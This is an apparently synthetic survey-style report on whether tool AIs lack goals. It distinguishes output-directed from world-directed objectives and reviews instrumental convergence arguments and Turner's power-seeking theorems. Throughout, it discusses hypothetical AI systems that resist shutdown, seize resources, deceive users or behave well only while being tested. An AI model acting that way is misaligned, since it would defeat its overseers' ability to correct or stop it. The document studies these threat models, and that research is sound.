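# World-directed and output-directed objectives: which kind of goal a tool AI must lack

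## What it means for a tool AI to have no goals

A tool AI is a system that works out an answer, a forecast or a plan and shows it to a person, who decides what to do. An agent AI carries out the plan itself. The distinction matters to the debate over whether very capable AI systems would try to gain power over people. The usual explanation of why they would assumes that they have goals, so some people argue that a tool with no goals would have no use for power. The strength of this argument depends on what "no goals" means, and people on both sides of the debate have used the phrase to mean two different things.

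### The argument in its 2012 form

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave the argument its best-known form in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his three main objections was that the Institute had neglected tool AI.

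Karnofsky's example of a tool AI was Google Maps. The software scores several possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. Karnofsky argued that the software as a whole isn't built to maximize any single quantity, so it has no reason to trick anyone to get more of it.

Karnofsky then wrote out the tool and the agent as two short sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate from an existing data set D which action A would maximise some parameter P. In the second step, the agent executes A, while the tool summarises the calculation for its user, stating what A is, what it would probably lead to along the way, and which other actions also score well. Programmers can swap one second step for the other wherever they can separate the calculation from the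 execution, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software. He wrote that describing the resulting program as "wanting" something was a category error.

Some people objected to Karnofsky that a tool would have to collect data, and that collecting data is already a way of acting in the world. He answered, in a part of the post that *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints, that the tool treats its data set, D, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool displays a suggestion about what to collect and why, and people decide whether to collect it.

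A year earlier, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) had described the design more exactly. Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute's work, argued by telephone and then by email about whether such a system was possible and whether it was safe. Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of code. It turns the user's request into a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. It then predicts the outcome of each available action from the fixed data, looks up the number for that outcome, and keeps the action with the highest number so far. The last line reports that action. Only the prediction step would have to surpass what people and computers could already do, and Tallinn said that step worried him.

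Karnofsky told Tallinn that such a program would be enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He said he worried most about someone using it to take control of the world. Tallinn pointed out that it would take little code to turn the program into an agent. A "master program" could repeatedly query it for the best packets to send over the internet to reach some target, and then send them. So the argument addresses only one of several dangers, that the software itself would work against its users in pursuit of some goal.

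A standard explanation of that danger is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) explain that an agent with more money, knowledge and lasting influence can usually get more of what it is after, whatever that is. On this account, agents seek power as a means to their goals, so a system with no goals has no such reason to seek it. This inference does not cover a system whose designers made power its final goal, or one to which people hand control. It looks sound within those limits, but the premise that the system has no goals is a problem.

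Karnofsky complained that his opponents had assumed the premise false without arguing for it. He quoted a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, one of the sources of the instrumental convergence claim, which defines an artificial intelligence as a system with "goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". His complaint was fair. Twelve years after he made it, Bales and colleagues conceded that the convergence claim relies on AI systems having goals of some kind, and that this assumption may deserve more scrutiny. But a system could have goals without trying to accomplish them by acting in the world, and Omohundro's definition combines the two.

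Karnofsky's description of software has held up less well than his complaint. In 2012 he wrote that every application he knew of worked essentially as a tool. Bales and colleagues mention Auto-GPT, which gave the chatbot ChatGPT internet access and other ways to interact, as a deliberate attempt to build in the structure of goal pursuit. Karnofsky later became much more concerned about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled that he had once considered the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate for the reason AI experts seemed unworried, and that getting to know the field changed his view. This is evidence about what the experts had in mind, but it does little to strengthen or weaken the argument itself.

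### Two readings of "no goals"

On a strong reading, a system with no goals doesn't rank or aim at anything. On a weak reading, it may rank many kinds of things, as long as it has no preferences about the state of the world or the distant future.

Hardly any useful program has no goals, if that means it never ranks options or aims at a result. Karnofsky's own list of tools includes Rybka, a chess program, and chess programs score positions and pick the move that leads to the best one they can find. A theorem prover searches an enormous number of candidate steps for the few that make up a proof. Karnofsky's sketch of a tool AI has a utility function in its first line and keeps whichever action scores highest. But he denied that the program as a whole, calculation plus report, amounts to an instruction to maximise anything.

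Much of the early criticism of tools and oracles (an oracle is a system that only answers questions) applies only to the strong reading. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, imagined someone proposing a question-answering AI that "wouldn't need any goals at all". He replied that an AI needs goals to decide how to think, since it has to pick good answers out of a vast space of bad ones. Tallinn similarly wrote to Karnofsky that an oracle has an implicit goal, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true, and that pretty much every AI system contains sub-functions with "maximise X" as their explicit goal. Both were right about this, but a spreadsheet's curve-fitting routine also maximises something, and nobody expects it to resist being switched off.

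Tallinn's test for oracle designs in the exchange shows how easily a person can confuse the two readings. He asked what a supposedly safe oracle would do with a really hard question, such as whether P equals NP. He took it that the oracle "obviously prefers a future where that question is answered", and asked what would then stop it from doing harm during the computation. That preference is not obvious, because a program can rank candidate answers by probability and print the best one without ranking futures. If the question is too hard for it, it prints a poor answer and marks it as improbable. To have the preference Tallinn describes, the program would also need a standard that scores a future with the answer above a future without it. Some designs would include such a standard, and training might produce one unintentionally.

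Chess programs may therefore count as having no goals under the weak reading. A chess program looks many moves ahead, but it searches only future board positions. Distracting the opponent and guarding the power cable are not legal moves, so the program never scores them. If its score instead depended on being listed as the winner in the tournament records, bribing the opponent or tampering with the records would count as a good move whenever it worked.

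A theorem prover can have either kind of objective. A forum comment on *Neutral AI* judges theorem-proving probably completely safe because it operates entirely within an abstract logic. Bales and colleagues make the opposite point, that an AI with the goal of proving theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. Both systems can be described as having the goal of proving theorems, but they rank different things. The commenter's prover ranks strings of symbols by whether they form a valid proof, and hiring an assistant does not make a string any more valid. The system in Bales and colleagues' survey ranks states of affairs by whether they contain more proved theorems, so money helps it.

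People have stated the weak reading directly, though it is hard to state well. A participant in the online reading group *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, which was discussing Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, described Google Maps as having the prosaic goal of arranging the pixels on the user's screen to represent the shortest route. The participant called it "hugely 'indifferent'" between states of the world that leave those pixels alone. Indifference is the right thing to look for, but the pixels are part of the world, so a system that preferred futures in which the screen shows the right route would have some reason to keep the screen switched on. Google Maps instead ranks routes, and the screen merely displays the result.

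The weak reading makes the premise easier to defend, but the argument then needs a further claim. A system that ranks nothing has no use for power. If a system only lacks preferences about the world, the same conclusion follows only if no other preferences make power useful. There is a good initial reason to believe that none do. Money, computers and staying switched on are all states of the world, so they can raise a score only if the score depends on the world. But it is harder than it sounds to tell whether a score does. Some preferences about the world also give a system no use for power. Bales and colleagues name the goal of doing nothing as an exception, and later writers have tied instrumental convergence to goals that are large and long-term. The survey also cites Eric Drexler, who holds that developers can and should build advanced AI systems without goals "in the relevant sense",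 though most of the disagreement is about which sense is relevant.

### The parts of an objective

"Goal" is too broad a term to be useful here. This report uses "objective" to mean the standard for ranking a system's outputs or actions, whether a designer wrote it or the system uses it itself. The standard must actually be used to rank them. As Karnofsky noted, one can fit a utility function to Google Maps' behaviour, or to any set of actions, so being able to describe a system this way doesn't show that it has an objective.

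A trained system can also end up with a different standard from the one its designer set. Bales and colleagues recount an experiment by Rohin Shah and co-workers, who trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. The system learned to pick up shields, which protected it, and kept doing so when it was put in a world without monsters. Its behaviour fitted a preference for shields, although the training score had rewarded apples and safety.

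The domain of an objective is the set of things it ranks. The objective of a program that helps run an umbrella shop might rank outputs (one forecast above another), histories of observations (sequences of readings from the till), or states of the world (how the shop is actually doing). The till readings usually match the state of the shop, but they would not if the till were faulty or someone had tampered with it.

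An objective's horizon is how far into the future consequences still count towards the score. An objective that counts a shop's takings until closing time today has a short horizon, and one that counts them over the next thirty years has a long one. An objective's scope is how much of the world it depends on, both in area and in the kinds of things included. An objective that depends only on one shop's umbrella sales has a narrow scope. One that also depends on the rival shop across the road, the town's bus timetable and the owner's health has a wide scope.

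An objective is bounded if a limited amount of something can fully satisfy it, or if it is confined to a limited place, time or amount of effort. "Sell fifty umbrellas by Saturday" is bounded because there is nothing left to gain after the fiftieth sale, whereas "Sell as many umbrellas as possible" is unbounded because another sale always counts. Tallinn made a similar point when he told Karnofsky that a powerful optimiser is safe only if it and all its sub-systems settle for enough of what they optimise, and if its interactions with its environment are limited. He expected both conditions to be hard to meet, partly because a program that maximises is simpler to write than one that stops at enough.

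### Five ways to score an output

The owner can judge the program's work in several ways, and they differ in how much of the score passes through the shop itself.

1. By the output's own features. A mathematician's proof either checks or does not. The shop's equivalent is a staff rota, which passes if every shift has two people on it and nobody works twice in one day.
2. By its fit to facts already fixed. The program estimates last year's umbrella sales from partial records, and the score is how close it came. Nothing it prints can change what the shop sold last year.
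3. By its fit to facts it may influence. The program forecasts next month's sales, the owner orders stock accordingly, and the score is how close the forecast came to the month's real figure.
4. By its predicted effects. The program draws up a sales plan, and the score is the sales that a model predicts if the owner carries the plan out.
5. By its actual effects. The owner tries the plan, and the score is what the shop really sells.

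An output-directed objective scores an output by its own features or its fit to fixed facts, regardless of what the output goes on to cause. Drawing up a rota and estimating last year's sales are objectives of this kind. A world-directed objective scores an output by states of the world that the system's outputs can change. If the objective is to increase real sales, anything that brings in customers raises the score, including methods the business owner never thought of and would not have allowed.

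People disagree about the two in between. Suppose customers would buy 100 umbrellas next month, and the owner orders exactly as many as the program forecasts. A forecast of 100 comes true, but so does a forecast of 40, because the shop then has only 40 to sell. One can call the objective output-directed because it is still only accuracy, a match between two numbers, or equally call it world-directed because the score depends on next month's sales, which the forecast changes. Much depends on how the program arrives at its number. It makes no use of its influence if it treats next month's sales as given and estimates them, but it does if it works out what the owner would do on reading each possible number and picks one that will then prove right.

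The sales plan is the harder case for Karnofsky, because his own sketch scores actions in this way. In his favour, the program computes the score before anyone reads the plan, so nothing that later happens in the shop can change it. The score also reflects only the predicted effects of carrying out the plan, not of displaying it, so more persuasive wording would not raise it. However, the program ranks the plan first because of the changes it would make to the world, and an owner who follows it supplies the step Karnofsky left out, which is carrying out the plan. If the program predicts that lying to customers about the weather would produce the highest sales, it will rank that plan first. Yudkowsky replied later in 2012 that routing plans through a person does not make the design problem much easier.

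Even Google Maps does not clearly belong at the safe end. It cannot change the length of a road, but it does change the traffic once enough drivers receive the same advice. When it chooses a route for its expected arrival time, it is choosing a plan by its predicted effect, though that effect is very small.

An objective's scope also matters. A program scored on real sales, but only on selling one umbrella before closing time, has little use for a bank loan. A program that only prints plans, but ranks them by total sales over the next century, may well recommend taking out the loan and then buying the rival across the road. This leaves two questions. Must a safe tool lack every objective, which would rule out chess programs and curve-fitting, or only objectives about the world and the distant future? If only those, how much useful work can people get from a program scored like the rota or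 the estimate of last year's sales?

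## How the instrumental convergence claim was narrowed to large, long-term goals

Whether a safe tool must lack every objective depends on how general instrumental convergence is. If nearly any goal gives a capable system reason to seek power, then even a chess program becomes dangerous once it is capable enough, and only a system without goals is safe. If the claim holds only for some goals, a tool can safely have the others. The best-known early statements of the claim, from 2008 and 2012, seemed to cover almost every goal. Later writers who took the danger seriously added conditions, mainly that the goal must be large and extend far enough into the future.

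### Claims about almost any goal

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued against the idea that an AI with a harmless goal would itself be harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" would develop certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He made the claim even more broadly in a conference talk the same year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), saying that he did not care what the goal was, or whether the system ran on neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.

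Omohundro's example was a chess robot. Unless its designers were very careful, he said, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and try to steal resources. Being turned off would be a very bad outcome by the robot's own values, because it would play no more chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), on Omohundro's website, adds that the robot would benefit from money to buy chess books and hire tutors.

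Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to the claim that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play none when you are off, you should try to stay on. But "play good chess" has two meanings. A robot might aim for as much good chess as possible to take place, in which case being off would severely set back its goal. Or it might aim for each move it makes to be a good one, in which case being off would not set back its goal, because it would make no moves and therefore no bad ones.

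Omohundro's definition of an intelligent system includes acting in the world to accomplish a goal, so his claim is about world-directed objectives. He also advised designers to write the goal in terms of what should happen in the world, because a robot told to maximise an internal count of its wins could just increase the count. So he allowed any goal, but only in systems that already had world-directed objectives. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018) objected that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of positions it searches. That is a good reply about existing chess programs, but it doesn't apply to a robot whose designers followed Omohundro's advice.

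In the talk, Omohundro said that AI systems would protect their utility functions from change, except in three odd cases. A system might have a utility function that refers to itself, such as one that rewards the system for storing a utility function of zero. It might delete a rarely used part of the function to save storage. Or it might adopt a desire for revenge and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. None of these exceptions depends on how large the goal is or how long it lasts.

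Omohundro later wrote that any goal that requires physical or computational resources would lead to similar subgoals. This condition excludes no program, since every program needs a computer. A meaningful restriction would cover only goals whose score keeps rising with more resources. It would exclude a calculator's goal, because electricity beyond what the calculator needs would not make its sums more correct.

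Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the claim more cautiously. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. He pointed out that filing a tax return is useful to people with many different aims, but nobody has a drive to do it. His formal thesis is that certain means would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The five means he discussed are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. However, in the paragraph introducing the thesis, he wrote that these things help with "almost any final goal", a much bolder claim than "a wide range".

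Bostrom's paper already includes a condition about time. His argument for self-preservation starts from an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future". Such an agent has reason to survive because it will probably be able to help achieve the goal later. This reason doesn't apply to an agent without such a goal, though Bostrom didn't spell this out or include it in the thesis.

He also listed other exceptions. An agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One that discounts the future very heavily may not develop a technology whose benefits would come late. If resources are hard to gather, or equally powerful rivals already hold them, trying to get more may not be worthwhile.

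Bostrom thought an agent with a small goal could still be unsafe. He imagined a superintelligence whose goals concerned only what happened on its home planet. Once it could build self-replicating space probes, it could gather resources from the rest of the universe with almost no effort. It could use them to run computers that planned better uses for the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. He made a similar argument about an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which keeps checking that it has made them.

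Caring only about the home planet limits a goal in space but not in time. An agent that cares about the planet forever can always use stronger defences, and so has a use for material from other stars. It would have no time to use that material if it cared about the planet only until the end of the week. Bostrom's other examples also involve larger goals than they seem to. He wrote that an AI that calculates the decimals of pi would turn on humanity if it expected this to result in more decimals. Like the system that ranks states of affairs by how many theorems get proved, this AI ranks futures by how many decimals get calculated, and there is always another one to calculate.

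### Goals large enough to benefit

In a 2020 report on the risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo made the size of the goal an explicit condition of the instrumental convergence claim. Like Karnofsky, he pointed out that some utility function fits practically any behaviour, so we can predict little about what an advanced AI will do from the mathematics of utility. He also doubted the analogy with people. Humans pursue money and influence as means to other ends, but evolution also gave them a direct desire for power, and it is hard to tell how much of their ambition comes from each.

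Ngo accepted Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, but wrote that it implies dangerous influence-seeking only in agents whose final goals are "large-scale enough" to benefit from things like survival and resources, and which pursue those things even when the results are extreme. He thought it unclear whether AGI systems would be like this. They might have small goals, follow rules of conduct, or carry out instructions as a calculator does, without goals of their own.

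He then divided goal-directed agency into six traits. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), an interview about the report, Filan suggested picturing these traits as sliders that may be at different settings in a system.

1. Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
2. Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
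3. Consequentialism: it judges plans by the value of the outcomes they produce.
4. Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects over large distances and long periods.
5. Coherence: its parts work together towards the plan it judges best.
6. Flexibility: it adapts its plan when circumstances change.

Ngo did not claim that the list of six traits was complete. The list is useful because a system can be very capable and still have almost none of some traits. For example, an AI trained on abstract, third-person data might build a sophisticated model of the world that does not include itself. A calculator probably has none of the six traits. A GPS navigator is slightly consequentialist, because it sends drivers on routes that depend on the traffic.

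Ngo wrote that an oracle could lack either planning or consequentialism. An oracle without much planning considers only a few kinds of plan, such as solving one sub-problem and then the next, so it never considers tricking its user into buying it more computers. An oracle without consequentialism may consider all sorts of answers, but it compares them by something other than their outcomes, such as how likely they are to be true, so it has no reason to trick the user. Lacking consequentialism is close to having an output-directed objective, and it looks like the more reliable protection, because anything that widens an oracle's search could make it dangerous if it is safe only because it considers few plans.

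A system could have every trait to a high degree and still not seek power. Ngo's example is a highly agentic AI whose goal is to remain subordinate to humans. A system could also have few of the traits and want power for its own sake. So the traits, including scale, are necessary only for seeking power as a means to something else.

In a 2022 paper on alignment and deep learning, Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann called the worrying goals "broadly-scoped goals", meaning goals that apply over long periods, at large scales, across many kinds of task, or in situations new to the system. They added the last two criteria to the earlier condition about scale. These additions matter because developers train systems on fairly small tasks, so a system would usually have to acquire a large goal by extending what it learned from those tasks to new settings.

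### Enough time to gain power and use it

Power may help achieve a large goal and still not be worth seeking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith complained that people, himself included, often leave instrumental convergence vague on this point. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) lists the conditions that would have to hold for an AI to rationally choose to try to take over the world. The following year, Carlsmith applied nearly the same list to "rogue" behaviour in general, meaning any attempt to gain or keep power in problematic and unintended ways. He grouped the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives.

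The agency conditions require that the system can search over plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out. This planning must also drive what the system does in the case at hand. A language model, for example, might write excellent plans without choosing its own words by their consequences. The system must also be coherent enough to finish what it starts, and its search must include plans for gaining power.

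One of the two motivation conditions, which Carlsmith calls consequentialism, is that some part of the system's motivation must focus on causing certain outcomes in the world. It need not be the main part, and the system need not value the outcomes for their own sake. Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants only to act as some hypothetical judge would approve. If the judge would approve of whatever best brings about some result in the world, the AI must work towards that result, and power may help it do so. This holds even though the objective looks output-directed, since no real event settles whether the judge would approve. An objective to produce outputs that meet a fixed standard can therefore still be world-directed, if the standard favours outputs that bring about some result in the world.

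The other motivation condition is an adequate time horizon. The system must care about consequences far enough ahead to have time both to gain power and to use it. If it has to finish a coding task in ten minutes, extra computers might help, but it may not have time to hack into them. A system that can gain and use power faster can be dangerous with a shorter horizon, so there is no fixed number of years below which a goal is safe.

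The classic argument often assumes that an AI will care about the whole future of the reachable universe, a step Carlsmith called "generally a weak point". Companies want AI systems that will, say, make money over the next year, which is some reason to expect them to care about outcomes a year ahead, but the argument assumes a much longer horizon. In 2025 he added that he knew of no strong argument that AI systems with truly unbounded horizons would be commercially useful, and that many tasks people want done are too short for a large-scale grab for power to be worthwhile. He expected some tasks to be longer, such as managing a retirement portfolio or helping a company grow for five years.

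An AI might also acquire a long horizon by accident. For example, an AI trained to be harmless might learn a version of harmlessness that includes preventing harm in the distant future. Carlsmith still thought that, by default, AI development was heading towards systems that meet the agency and motivation conditions or something close to them. But he expected people to get a lot of useful mental work from systems that fail at least one of the conditions, including those that do not optimise for real-world consequences and those with short horizons.

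The incentive conditions compare the system's best rogue plan with its best alternative. Carlsmith illustrated them with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting about $10 million, but would then have to live on the run. In Carlsmith's terms, her choice depends on her satisfaction (how happy she is in her job), ambition (how much she wants the money if she has to live on the run), inhibition (how much she dislikes lying and stealing) and failure aversion (how much she fears getting caught).

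Suppose, for illustration, that she values keeping her job at 40, the money at 100, lying and stealing at −30, and failure at −50. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × (100 − 30) + 0.5 × (−50) = 10, which is less than 40, so she stays honest. If she had the same goals but were 99 per cent sure of success, the theft would be worth 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × (−50) = 68.8, and she would steal.

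Carlsmith used this kind of comparison to explain why earlier writers could say so little about incentives. They usually imagined an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. It would not need to fear failure, and if it had a strong aversion to lying, it could probably find a way that involved no lies. Almost any preference for the world after a takeover would then be enough to motivate one. For a weaker AI, the risk of failure and its aversions also matter, and it may prefer a comfortable alternative even if it has a long-term goal.

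### When power does not rank the options

These conditions came from informal argument. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asked how much of the original claim can be proved. He was responding to two sceptics: J. Dmitri Gallow, who had argued that some instrumental goals are convergent but that power is probably not one of them, and David Thorstad, who had criticised the existing theorems about power-seeking. Tarsney agreed that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general version of the claim.

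He modelled a choice as a decision tree, a branching diagram of decisions and chance events in which every path ends in one of a finite set of outcomes. At any point in the tree, each strategy available to the agent gives it a "lottery", which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it has a wider range of lotteries to choose from.

Tarsney represented ignorance about an agent's goals by giving the agent a random utility function. No outcome is more likely than another to get a high value, and no range of values is ruled out. He excluded the function that gives every outcome the same value, since an agent with that function has no goals. He then defined four ways in which position A can give more power than position B, and worked out how the agent would choose between the two positions.

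| A gives more power than B if | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | It is more likely to choose A |
| A widens B's set of lotteries in every direction | It is almost certain to choose A |
| A offers more than B once some outcomes swap places | It is at least as likely to choose A |
| A widens B's set in every direction once some outcomes swap places | It is more likely to choose A |

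The claim is partly true. On the simplest definition of power, for example, an agent usually has more power if it survives, because a destroyed agent faces just one lottery over outcomes, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same one by doing nothing.

But many pairs of positions don't fit any row of the table, and Tarsney proved that no definition of power can cover all of them. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Position B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the rest prefers A, which is worth 1 to it, against 5/6 for B. An agent that wants one outcome and doesn't care about the others prefers B, which is worth 1/2 to it, against 1/3 for A. Which position offers more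 useful power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

Tarsney thought this mattered less for agents with a real chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. He concluded that the claim may predict relatively little about agents in a world with many others of similar strength, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. His conclusion agrees with Carlsmith's point that the classic argument relies on takeover being easy.

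The result does not directly address long-term goals, because Tarsney does not assign dates to outcomes. But if we know that a system's score is final at closing time, we know a good deal about its goals. That system faces a short tree, and few of its branches are likely to lead to anything like absolute power. Tarsney did not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random, and he left open whether their values will make them disinclined to seek power.

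### Long-term planning agents as a target for regulation

The restriction to long-term goals also appears in legal proposals. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell argued in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not allow developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". They defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. They also wanted strict controls on the resources needed to build one. They preferred a ban to a safety test because, they argued, a capable enough agent could recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

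Their definition excludes many AI systems. A chess program that ranks moves by board positions is not a long-term planning agent, however well it plays. But the definition concerns how a system ranks plans and does not require the system to carry them out, so Karnofsky's tool would meet the definition if it ranked actions by their effects over decades.

The words "designed to" exclude a system that acquires a long horizon nobody designed, which the harmlessness example shows could happen. If Carlsmith is right that a faster system needs less time to gain power and use it, any fixed number of years in a law would become too lenient as AI systems improved.

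### Whether dangerous goals are still the typical case

One could accept all these conditions and still think they change little in practice, because most possible goals meet them. A reader of Ngo's work argued this to him online with an analogy. Nobody knows what the most distant Earth-sized planet in our galaxy looks like, but we can be sure it doesn't match a particular map, because the map shows only one of a vast number of possible surfaces. The reader thought that safe goals were a similarly tiny part of the space of possible goals, and that the burden of proof should therefore fall on anyone who expects AI to be fine by default.

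Ngo replied that this was circular, because the argument assumes that goals are unbounded and consequentialist by default and then concludes that bounded or non-consequentialist ones are very hard to get. He wrote that we know unbounded, large-scale goals give rise to convergent instrumental goals, but we don't understand the space of goals well enough to say that nearly all of it leads to disaster. He allowed that theorems about coherent preferences might supply the missing support, but said that nobody had answered the critics of this use of them. The reader denied having assumed this, though he conceded that he might have, and the exchange ended there.

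Ngo seems right about the argument as it stood. How common a type of goal is depends on how one counts goals, and the planet analogy gives no way to count them. Developers also don't pick goals at random. Carlsmith cites Ben Garfinkel's point that although most ways of arranging car parts don't make a working car, this is no reason to expect a factory-built car not to work. This comparison holds only if developers can steer a system's goals as well as engineers can assemble a car, which Carlsmith calls an open empirical question.

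A better argument for the pessimistic view is that a general ability to reach goals is hard to confine. Ngo accepts much of this argument, which he credited to Yudkowsky in the 2022 interview. It says that people want an AI to think flexibly and find larger patterns in everything except the goals they gave it, and to reason about how to use anything that helps except the people around it. Ngo agreed that such exceptions become less natural as a system gets more intelligent. But he doubted that this would be decisive for systems only somewhat better than humans, which might become very good at research before they became very good at gaining power.

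Ngo was also sceptical of attempts to make a system competent without giving it long-term goals. He told Filan that something in a highly competent system's training must have pushed it to achieve things over long periods. Researchers may call the system myopic, meaning that it optimises only for the immediate step or task, but Ngo had not seen anyone explain how that pressure could make it competent without also making it pursue long-term goals.

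## What the objective ranks: outputs, observations or world states

Ngo and his reader couldn't agree on how common dangerous goals are, partly because neither had a way to count goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) offered one. It proved that in many environments, an agent that maximises its reward will avoid shutdown under most of the reward functions it could have. The theorem assigns rewards to states of the environment, so it is about world-directed objectives. Alexander Turner later repeated the count for other kinds of objective. The tendency to avoid shutdown disappeared when the objective ranked complete histories of the agent's actions and observations.

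### Counting reward functions

The theorem uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. The environment has a finite number of states, and the chances of reaching each next state depend only on the current state and the agent's action. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects on each step it spends there. A policy specifies the agent's action in every state. Under an optimal policy, the agent collects the most reward, with a discount rate setting how much later rewards count.

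Turner and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a map of eight states. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave. The left side has a lower state, where the agent can stay indefinitely, and an upper state, which it can visit but must leave immediately. The right side has matching lower and upper states, but the agent can stay in either.

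Everything the agent can do on the left therefore has a counterpart on the right. On either side, it can stay in the lower state or keep moving between the two states. On the right, it can also settle in the upper state.

For any reward function that makes left the best choice, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right always makes right the best choice. For example, if the left-hand states were worth 1 each and all the others 0, their counterparts on the right are worth 1 each after the swap. The choice reverses because the agent can now earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before, while the left offers only what the matching options on the right used to offer, which was less.

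Repeating the swap restores the original reward function, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one. Each reward function that favours left therefore has its own counterpart that favours right.

Here, "most" refers to a count over versions of a reward function, one for each way of assigning its numbers to the states. If all eight numbers differ, there are 40,320 versions. Whichever reward function one starts from, going right is optimal in at least as many versions as going left. Sometimes it is optimal in more, because going right offers an extra option.

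This proof works for any discount rate, but few environments contain such an exact copy. The paper therefore adds a more widely applicable theorem about an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time. That agent's average reward depends only on the state or cycle of states in which it ends up. The theorem compares the sets of these endings that different choices leave open.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one final state, or stay for ever in either of two other states. If a reward function's values are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the resulting functions that favour shutdown never outnumber those that favour avoiding it, and for some initial reward functions they are fewer. In Pac-Man, dying to a nearby ghost leads to one frozen "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings. Most reward functions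 over Pac-Man's screens therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

The theorem describes where such agents tend to end up, but usually not how they get there. A robot might pass through the middle of a room even if few reward functions would make it stay there for ever. Shutdown is an exception because an agent that enters it can't leave.

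The more powerful position is also not always the better choice. In a small environment in the paper, one move leads to a state with more power (3/4 against 2/3, on the paper's measure), but that move is optimal for only a third of random reward functions and is a detour for the rest.

Turner and colleagues assumed optimal policies and a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, and they wrote that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjectured that agents with long horizons would gather resources at the expense of others.

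### One machine with three kinds of objective

Turner later argued that the theorem does not depend on Markov decision processes. The counting argument works whenever an agent has a finite set of possible outcomes, gives each a utility, and picks the course of action with the highest expected utility. An outcome could be a state, a sequence of observations, or a full record of actions and observations, and the result depends on which of these the objective ranks.

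Suppose a machine first chooses "off" or "on", then takes two more actions, each either a or b. After "off", its screen stays blank whatever the machine does. After "on", the screen shows each action as the machine takes it. The machine has eight possible action sequences: "off" followed by aa, ab, ba or bb, and "on" followed by the same four.

If we draw a utility for each distinct outcome independently and at random from the same continuous range, each outcome is equally likely to be the best one. We then only have to count the outcomes on each side.

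| What the utility ranks | Outcomes after "off" | Outcomes after "on" | Chance that "on" is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation histories | 1 (blank, blank) | 4 (aa, ab, ba, bb) | 4/5 |
| Last observations | 1 (blank) | 2 (a, b) | 2/3 |
| Action histories | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |

The machine and its switch are the same in all three rows. An objective over observation histories cannot distinguish the four things the machine might do after "off", because all four produce the same blank observations. An objective over action histories can distinguish them, so "off" does not reduce the variety of histories it can rank.

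Longer runs make the difference larger. With ten further actions instead of two, there are 1,024 observation histories after "on" and still only one after "off", so "on" is best with probability 1,024/1,025. The probability stays at 2/3 if the objective ranks last observations and at 1/2 if it ranks action histories.

This matches the pattern Turner found, in which instrumental convergence is strong for utilities over observation histories and moderate for rewards based on states. It is absent for utilities over action-observation histories in a deterministic world, where the agent's actions determine what it will observe, so only the actions need counting. He expected no interesting convergence in a world with chance events either, but he didn't prove it.

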